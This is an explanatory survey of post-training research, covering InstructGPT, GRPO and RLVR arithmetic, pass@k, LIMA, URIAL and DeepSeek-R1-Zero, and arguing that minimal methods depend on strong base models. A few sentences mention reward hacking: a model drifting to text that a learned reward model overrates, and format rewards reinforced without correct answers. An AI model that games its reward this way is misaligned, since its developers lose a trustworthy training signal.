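# Strong pretrained base models as the precondition for simpler post-training

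## Base models, post-training and what makes a method minimal

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large body of text. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. For some years, this involved thousands of human-written answers and several stages of training. Researchers have since tried minimal methods, which use few examples, few stages or little reward information. These methods work remarkably well on some base models but hardly at all on others of the same size.

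*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models have about three billion parameters and started from similar low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

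The two models differed more sharply in mathematics. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same pair with one reinforcement learning recipe. Qwen improved substantially on problems ranging from easy to hard. Llama barely improved, and it got worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Over training, Llama began to open its responses with the box meant for the final answer, before any working, and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

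So the recipe cannot be the whole explanation, and some of the credit or blame belongs to the base.

### What a base model does with a question

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining optimizes a model to continue text like its training text, which is a different task from following instructions. The pretraining objective weights every token in the corpus equally, whether it belongs to a good answer or a bad one.

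In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, a short Python function and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 returned four options lettered A to D but didn't answer the question. This is a reasonable continuation, since many questions on the web are followed by multiple-choice options. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained the behavior in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

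The prompt was cherry-picked, and GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time. So the model already produced the wanted behavior, along with others, and much of the later debate is about how much post-training does beyond changing how often each behavior appears.

### The pipeline that minimal methods cut down

Ouyang and colleagues changed GPT-3's behavior with three stages of training and called the result InstructGPT. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages as the standard recipe in early post-training work. Minimal methods are easiest to understand as this recipe with parts removed.

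Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers. A separate reward model with six billion parameters was then trained on these rankings to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. Its loss for a pair was −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), where r is the score and the sigmoid function σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other.

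The last stage was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model answered prompts from another set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its SFT version, because a model that drifts far enough can produce text that the reward model scores too highly. PPO also trains a value model to predict each answer's score, so that the update depends on whether the answer scored higher than predicted. This process is cumbersome, and Wang, Ramnath and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the one in training, the reference copy, the reward model and the value model.

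The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples, so prompting alone closed part of the gap. The training also took far less compute than pretraining, with 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. That may be right, but the small amount of compute is weak evidence for it, because compute doesn't measure what a model learned.

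Each minimal method removes part of the pipeline. LIMA drops the reward model and reinforcement learning, keeping only SFT on a thousand examples. URIAL drops training altogether and puts three examples in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero drops SFT and the learned reward model, and trains the base model with reinforcement learning alone. Experiments with random rewards keep the reinforcement learning but remove the information from the reward.

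A "minimal" method uses little supervision and few training stages, but it can still require a lot of compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that later doubled.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

R1-Zero could do without a reward model because its questions had checkable answers. Lambert and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A fixed rule takes the place of the learned judge:

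v(x, y) = α if answer y to question x is correct, and 0 otherwise.

For mathematics, a rule-based reward compares the model's final result with the known answer. For instruction following, it tests whether the text meets a stated constraint, and for code, in DeepSeek's version, it runs test cases. Nobody has to rank responses, and there is no learned judge to exploit, which was DeepSeek's stated reason for avoiding neural reward models in reasoning tasks. The obvious drawbacks are that many tasks have no such rule and that a right answer reached by bad reasoning earns the full reward.

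In *Tülu 3*, RLVR came last, after SFT and preference training, and it added little. The 8B model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, and the 70B model stayed at 93.5%. DeepSeek instead applied the same kind of reward directly to a base model.

Most of the experiments in this debate use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It removes PPO's value model, typically a network about as large as the one in training. In place of a learned prediction of the score, GRPO uses the average score of several answers to the same question. One training step goes like this:

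1. The model answers a question G times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and R1-Zero used 16. These sampled answers are called rollouts.
2. The rule (or a reward model, in the original version) gives each answer i a reward r_i.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
4. Every token in answer i takes the same advantage. If it is positive, the update raises the probability of those tokens in their context; if negative, it lowers them.
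5. A clip limits the change. The algorithm tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability at sampling time, and stops rewarding movement once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

With ε = 0.2, if a token in a good answer had probability 0.50, raising it above 0.60 doesn't improve the objective any further. For a token in a bad answer with the same starting probability, the same is true of lowering it below 0.40. The published objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which some later recipes omit, including the one used in the *OctoThinker* comparison of Qwen and Llama.

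In a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the correct answer's advantage is as large as those of the three wrong answers combined. With rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0, the three correct answers get +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 leaves the advantages unchanged, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold.

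GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so a question contributes nothing to the update if all four answers are wrong. Every reward then equals the mean, and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so training code has to treat 0/0 as zero. The same happens if all four answers are correct.

If k of a group's G answers are correct, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is √(k(G − k)) / G. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this number sets the strength of the update. It is largest when the group splits evenly between correct and wrong answers, and zero when the group is unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Applied to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured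 solve rates, this formula implies that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal.

A variant called DAPO keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses it for this purpose. Filtering avoids wasted updates, but it cannot supply a correct answer to a model that never produces one. If a coin toss replaced the checker, it would mark some answers right and others wrong in most groups, producing advantages of the usual size that had no connection to correctness.

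### Pass@k

Pass@k, a standard measure, is the chance that at least one of a model's k sampled answers to a question is correct. If the model solves the question with probability p on each try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice nobody knows p, and plugging an estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, it gives 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, whereas plugging the estimate p = 1/4 into the earlier formula gives 0.44.

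Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The second figure, pass@100, counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 samples is correct, so it overstates practical performance when nobody can pick out the correct one. In RLVR, the checker identifies the correct samples, so pass@k with k equal to the group size G is the chance that a GRPO group contains at least one correct answer to reinforce.

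Chen, Tworek and colleagues show three example problems, which Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. The two formulas give the other values in this table for a hypothetical GRPO run with groups of 16.

| Chance of solving in one try | Pass@16 | Pass@100 | Groups of 16 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 19% |
| 0.17 | 95% | over 99% | 5% |
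| 0.005 | 8% | 39% | 92% |

The middle problem is the best material for training. The hardest one is nearly useless at first, although the model can solve it.

### Three meanings of a "strong" base

Everyone in this debate agrees that minimal methods need a strong base model. They often mean different things by it.

One meaning of "strong" is that the model has many parameters and was pretrained with a lot of compute. This is the easiest sense to measure, but it does not explain the opening puzzle by itself, since Qwen and Llama had about the same number of parameters. Size alone also does not produce an assistant. The contractors who judged InstructGPT preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

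The content of the training data also matters, separately from model size. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the programming problems in one try, while a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2%. The difference was that Codex had been trained on a large amount of Python. Developers now often add such material in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected mix rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that a difference in pretraining explained the gap between Qwen and Llama, but they couldn't check directly because the developers had disclosed too little.

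The remaining meaning is coverage: how much probability the base already gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest value, over all questions and answers, of

π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x),

where π* is the ideal trained model and each π is the probability of answer y to question x. Roughly, it is the number of samples one must draw from the base before a good answer turns up by luck. If the ideal model gives a certain solution a probability of 0.2 and the base gives it 0.001, the ratio is 200. Foster and colleagues prove that, up to a cap set by how closely training must stay to the base, this number is a floor on the computation that any algorithm in their framework needs. Clever exploration can reduce the number of reward checks, but it does not get around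 the floor. The proof concerns a simplified class of models, so it is a guide to real training and not a guarantee about it.

Coverage can also get worse while a model gets better at predicting text, which is the usual measure of pretraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, sometimes saw this when they trained small models on a graph-reasoning task. They prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best, but write that the need for coverage in GRPO is "less well understood".

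Of these meanings, size and data are things a developer chooses, while coverage is a property of the resulting model and varies by task. A base model might cover school mathematics well because it is very large, because its corpus contained many worked solutions, or because the corpus included the test questions. Saying that reinforcement learning needs a base with good coverage is therefore close to saying that it needs something to reinforce, and the main disagreement is about where the coverage comes from and how much is left for post-training to do. Some researchers emphasize scale and others the training corpus. Still others hold that pretraining supplies nearly everything and post-training mostly selects a style of answer, while their critics reply that post-training still contributes a great deal.

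## The view that post-training only brings out what pretraining taught

OpenAI had described its post-training as a way of unlocking what GPT-3 could already do. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team from Meta AI and three universities, turned a similar intuition into the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it which of the formats it has already seen it should use with people. They inferred that if post-training mostly teaches a style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough, which is easier to test than the hypothesis itself.

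Good results from a small training set would fit the hypothesis without proving it, because a thousand examples could also teach a model something new. If a weak base model did badly after the same training, that wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, since the model would have little to bring out. The hypothesis therefore assumes a strong base, and Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusion to "a strong pretrained language model". They don't define "strong" or say how much new learning would count as more than superficial. Later researchers tried to address the question of how much by restating the hypothesis in terms of program length.

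### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the corollary with a model also called LIMA. They built it from Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA using only supervised fine-tuning.

Of the 1,000 training examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, half of them on science and technology. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, or about 750 per example.

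They selected for style as well as quality. A Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, with a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. They dropped answers that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers. Many of the answers they wrote themselves acknowledge the question before answering it. Thirteen of the examples show a full or partial refusal of a harmful request.

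Training made 15 passes over this set. Over those passes, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange text while its answers got better. The researchers therefore couldn't use this usual sign of overfitting to decide when to stop, so they picked a checkpoint by hand, using 50 separate prompts.

The main test used 300 new prompts, 230 from the team and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw two answers to each prompt and chose the better one or called it a tie. LIMA's answer won or tied against GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA beat Alpaca 65B, which the team made by training the same LLaMA base on 52,000 examples, by a wider margin than it beat DaVinci003.

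The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and the other 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 9 answers were excellent and 4 failed. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

The paper's best evidence for the hypothesis is perhaps a smaller experiment on conversation. None of the 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 live tests. The team then added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model. Failed turns fell from 15 of 42 to 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are very few to learn conversation from, so the base model could plausibly already do most of it, although the test covered only ten conversations.

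### What LIMA did not test

Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure the relative importance of pretraining and post-training. A test of this should hold the base model fixed and vary the post-training. Only the comparison with Alpaca does so, and Alpaca also used supervised fine-tuning, on examples that OpenAI's models wrote. DaVinci003, Bard, Claude and GPT-4 were all built on other base models. Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LLaMA-65B, so their results can't show how much LIMA lost by skipping it.

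LIMA did not test whether 1,000 examples suffice on a weaker base model. Its ablations, which varied one property of the training data at a time, used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA instead of the 65-billion-parameter one. ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 6.

- For diversity, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 wikiHow examples, which are all "how to" questions. Stack Exchange gave significantly better answers, though the two sites differ in other ways too.
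- For quality, they compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. Filtering was worth about half a point.
- For quantity, they kept doubling the filtered set until it was 16 times as large. The grades stayed flat.

The sets had at least 2,000 examples because, according to a footnote, the small model could learn from 1,000 but trained more stably with 2,000 or more. This hints that weaker bases need more examples, and it is the closest the paper comes to addressing that question. But the team never trained both sizes on the same 1,000 examples and compared each with a heavily tuned version of itself, so the importance of a strong base is more an assumption of *LIMA* than a finding.

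### The same data on other bases

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) trained two weaker open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's single-turn examples. They compared these with the same base models trained on much larger instruction sets, with 59,300 examples for the 7B model and 56,200 for the 30B.

With GPT-4 as the judge, MPT-7B trained on the small LIMA set beat MPT-7B trained on the full instruction set in about 55% of comparisons. For MPT-30B, the figure was about 61%. On a suite of 34 standard benchmarks, the LIMA versions improved on the base models but scored below the versions trained on the full set. The 30B model's largest gap was in reading comprehension, which is unsurprising because its full instruction set contained many reading comprehension exercises.

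The number of examples mattered much less than their content. At 7B, a random 5,000 examples from the larger set matched the full set on the benchmarks, and at 30B, 1,000 were enough. The two bases had different instruction sets, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so this difference may not mean that a stronger base needs fewer examples, though that would agree with LIMA's footnote. Mixing LIMA's examples with one of these small subsets gave good results on both kinds of test.

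Fine-tuning on a thousand examples was enough for GPT-4 to prefer the answers of even a modest 7B model. However, GPT-4 has a known tendency to favor long, confident answers with bullet points, and the LIMA versions gave longer answers with more bullets than the models they were compared with. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have preferred the answers for their length, and they did not check the lengths of winning and losing answers.

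*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* selected examples by length alone, training Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA's curated set in 46.3% of comparisons, tied in 25.4% and lost in 28.3%. The results were nearly the same with Google's PaLM 2 as judge. The model also beat one trained on the full Alpaca set in 72.4% of comparisons. Either long examples are better training data or the judges favor long answers. In both cases, a small set is enough to win, and careful curation looks less essential than Zhou and colleagues considered it.

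Using human judges may not solve this. In *LIMA*, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, so people may well share GPT-4's tastes. A preference test mainly shows which answer readers like. Readers will often not notice when a model has learned to sound like an assistant without becoming more accurate, and the hypothesis depends on that distinction.

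The widest test so far relies mostly on benchmarks with right answers. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from 12 bases of 7 to 9 billion parameters. LIMA's examples brought little improvement compared with the same number from Alpaca or UltraChat, another general instruction set. On the three bases where they compared sizes, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000. These results are consistent with the corollary about small sets, but they don't show an advantage for LIMA's particular set.

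Results depended heavily on the base model, with some improving on almost any training set and others barely improving at all. The best predictor of success was the probability the base already assigned to the training text, and higher probability tended to mean larger gains. This is roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning draws out existing behavior, although it is only a correlation. All 12 bases date from 2024 or earlier and are close in size, so the study can't separate weak bases from strong ones by scale. Some abilities also level off later, and other researchers have found that skills such as mathematics keep improving well past the first thousand examples.

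### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the token choices of base and tuned models, a more direct way to find out what post-training changes than counting examples. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most likely next token. At each position, they then gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranked the base model's candidates for the next token by probability.

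A position counted as unshifted if the base model ranked the tuned model's token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower. In a comparison of Llama-2-7B with its official chat version on 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. About 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in three pairs of models, including one based on Mistral-7B.

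One of their examples is a question about who created Superman. After the words "two American comic book", the tuned model gives "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gives "writers" 58% and ranks "artists" third, at 13%. The position counts as marginal, and the choice of word clearly makes no substantive difference.

The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. They included greetings and thanks, words that open a list, connectives such as "However", and refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were usually also the words the base model ranked highest. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

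This is good evidence that the base model already has the facts. It is weaker evidence that post-training does little, because at every position the base continues from the tuned model's text instead of its own. At the reported rates, a 200-token answer would contain about 45 positions where the base ranked a different token first, including about 16 where the tuned model's token was outside the base's top three. If the base were writing alone, any of these differences could change the rest of its answer. Counting tokens also gives each one the same weight, although a single "cannot" near the start can determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

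### URIAL: three examples and no training

If a base model mainly needs a suitable opening, a prompt might provide it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens placed before every question. It contains a general description of a helpful and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with example answers. One asks for common types of renewable energy, another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third asks how best to torture a friend who stole money. The third answer is a polite refusal with some advice. The other two start with a greeting, give a numbered list and end with a friendly remark.

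In-context learning means giving a base model examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues mainly added a particular style of example. Plain examples raised Llama-2-7B's score from 2.90 to only 3.18 on their five-point scale. Using similar questions and their answers, looked up in a collection of 800,000 pairs, raised it to 3.72, and URIAL's fixed examples raised it to 4.33. A different set of three examples in the same style worked just as well on Mistral-7B.

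The scores are averages over six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety, on a test set of 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 graded every quality except safety, which ChatGPT graded.

| Base | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL scored below the tuned version of the weakest base model and above the tuned versions of the two stronger ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that when a base model is well pretrained, SFT and RLHF may matter less than people had believed. They added that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act over several steps.

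The table partly supports them. URIAL's score clearly rises with the quality of the base model, but whether it beats the tuned version also depends on how good the tuned version is. Mistral-7B is a better base than Llama-2-7B, yet its tuned version scored slightly lower than Llama-2-7B's. Much of URIAL's win on Mistral may therefore be due to a weak tuned version.

URIAL's lower average on Llama-2-7B came mostly from safety, where it scored 4.29 against a perfect 5.00 for the tuned version. The two scored almost the same on the other five qualities, with URIAL slightly ahead on helpfulness. Using eight examples raised URIAL's safety score to 4.97 but lowered all its other scores.

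On a sample of 100 prompts, human judges called 71.1% of the Mistral comparisons a tie, preferred URIAL in 20.0%, and preferred the tuned version in 8.9%. The results for Llama-2-70B were similar. This fits the claim that a prompt can achieve most of what tuning does, at least for single questions like those in the test set.

### Where in-context examples fall short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the same prompt on newer base models with a different test, MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. The official tuned models in this table had the post-training their developers chose.

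| Base | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
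| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beats the tuned models only on first answers, and only for the two bases where Lin and colleagues had already found it ahead. GPT-4-Base with URIAL trails the tuned GPT-4 by a full point on the first answer and by four points on the follow-up, whereas the gap should be smallest for the best models in the table if a strong base made tuning unnecessary.

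From Llama 2 to Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters, URIAL's first-answer score rose by 0.10, while the official tuned version's rose by 1.59. Meta's post-training may have improved, or the newer base model may have gained abilities that three examples couldn't bring out. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but either one counts against the idea that a better base model makes a short prompt sufficient.

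Adding follow-up questions to the prompt's examples partly remedies the poor follow-up scores. URIAL's three examples contain none, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. A few more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, still a full point below the tuned version.

They also found that part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues had made the models always choose the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition. Under those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Tuned models did about equally well under almost any settings. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the base model's most likely continuation was often already a decent answer. On this evidence, tuning did less to make good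 answers possible than to make them reliable when the model samples at random.

Another experiment tested which parts of the three examples mattered. When the prompt contained only the model answers, Mistral scored 6.94, nearly as high as with the complete examples. With only the questions, it scored 5.90, lower than with no examples. It scored 4.13 when each question was paired with an answer from a different type of task, and 6.24 when the answer was to a different question of the same type. So the examples seem to work largely by showing what kind of answer is wanted, although correct answers still helped.

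When Zhao and colleagues added more examples to the prompt from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality examples, the first-answer scores leveled off after 10 to 30. Searching for the best examples to add worked better, and adding three raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81. The search used MT-Bench questions to choose the examples, so the improvement is somewhat overstated, and the official tuned version still scored higher, at 8.27.

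The fairest comparison gives prompting and fine-tuning the same examples. On Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods did about equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match it. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions. It improved the models' handling of longer conversations even though every example was a single exchange, whereas adding examples to the prompt made their handling worse, eventually worse than that of the plain base model.

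These results are more favorable to the hypothesis than to URIAL. A prompt is a limited way to influence a model, so its failure doesn't show that the base model lacks the ability. Fine-tuning Mistral on at most 4,000 examples, a small set by the field's standards, nearly matched the follow-up score of its official version. When the researchers switched to a lower-quality set, performance fell much less for fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B than for fine-tuned Mistral, and they suggest that better pretraining can partly make up for worse examples.

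### Reasoning models and the limits of "style"

Lin and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's long worked solutions. They fed its answers to smaller Qwen models one token at a time and recorded how often a smaller model's most likely next token differed from the one in the answer.

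Disagreement between an ordinary chat model and its base fell as the answer got longer and then stayed low, as in the earlier study. The large reasoning model's disagreement with a 1.5-billion-parameter base fell to about 20% of positions, but then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The difference in size doesn't seem to explain this, since a reasoning model of the base's size agreed closely with the large one throughout. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

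Most of the disputed tokens nonetheless seem stylistic. Words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" were common among them, and the tokens clustered at the start of sentences. Li and colleagues used this pattern to combine two models, a large one that started sentences and a smaller one that finished them. On four demanding benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance with 30% to 50% less computation, so much of the benefit evidently came from the first few words of each sentence.

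This makes it hard to separate style from ability. Zhou and colleagues had themselves suspected that LIMA's habit of acknowledging a question before answering it helped by starting a chain of thought. If writing "wait" leads a model to check its arithmetic and find a mistake, the word is part of a format the base model had already seen and also part of how the model gets the right answer.

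## The view that reinforcement learning from a base model needs a large one

If a base model already has most of what it needs to reason, reinforcement learning should be able to bring out that ability without example answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this with R1-Zero. It also reported that the same method had failed on smaller models, and concluded that the method's success is "highly dependent on the underlying model capacity".

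### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses only 37 billion. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the researchers skipped SFT because human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so imitating them may keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

The researchers put each question into a short template. It describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about a problem and then answers it, with tags around the thinking and the answer. The template doesn't ask for reflection or recommend any strategy, because the researchers wanted to see what would develop without such hints.

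The reward combined a rule-based check of the final answer with a format reward for keeping the thinking inside its tags. Neither part scored the reasoning. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, but the researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check with rules.

Each GRPO step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. The 10,400 steps took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and DeepSeek estimates that they cost $202,000.

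The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first version of the paper), close to the 79.2% of OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model of the time. Majority voting, which takes the most common of many sampled answers, raised R1-Zero's accuracy to 86.7%.

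The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor length. Three people listed words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and these became five to seven times as frequent over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one answer from partway through training, the model stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote that it had had an "aha moment", and went back to the beginning.

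The base model was already quite good at mathematics. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, its accuracy started at about 55% and rose to about 90%. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge in their conclusion that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and they think hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it.

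### The smaller models that failed

DeepSeek had first tried smaller models, including a 7B dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a 16B mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they got longer, without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with a 32B dense model and with mixture-of-experts models of 230B and 671B. DeepSeek therefore advises researchers who want to test reinforcement learning from a base model to use a sufficiently large one.

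This is useful testimony from a team that made the method work, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The account omits the names of the two small models, how long they trained, and which questions they trained on. The 32B model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so the training corpus may well have changed along with the size.

"Large" is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. V3 has about 20 times as many parameters as the 32B dense model but uses only slightly more per token (37 billion against 32 billion). After reinforcement learning, the 32B model reached 47.0% on AIME, far below R1-Zero. If size explains this gap, the total number of parameters must account for most of it, but the two models also differ in their pretraining.

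### Why a weak base has so little to learn from

Low coverage is a plausible cause of the failures. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, the chance that a group of 16 contains a correct answer to learn from is pass@16, or 1 − (1 − p)^16. The table applies this formula to R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME and to two hypothetical weaker models. The last column shows how many answers per question the weaker models would need to match R1-Zero's 93% chance.

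| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of 16 with a correct answer | Such groups per step of 32 questions | Group size needed for 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | 93% | 30 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 5 | 270 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 | 2,700 |

At p = 0.001, only about 40% of steps would include a correct answer. A smaller model can partly compensate by generating more answers, since each one takes less computation. A 7B model needs roughly a fifth of V3's computation per token, but at p = 0.01 it would need 17 times as many answers, so it would still use about three times as much computation to get the same chance.

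The format reward may make matters worse. If every answer in a group is wrong but some use the tags correctly, the rewards still differ, so training reinforces using the tags without teaching any mathematics. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, found that strict format rewards hurt base models that were poor at following instructions, and left such rewards out of their own recipe.

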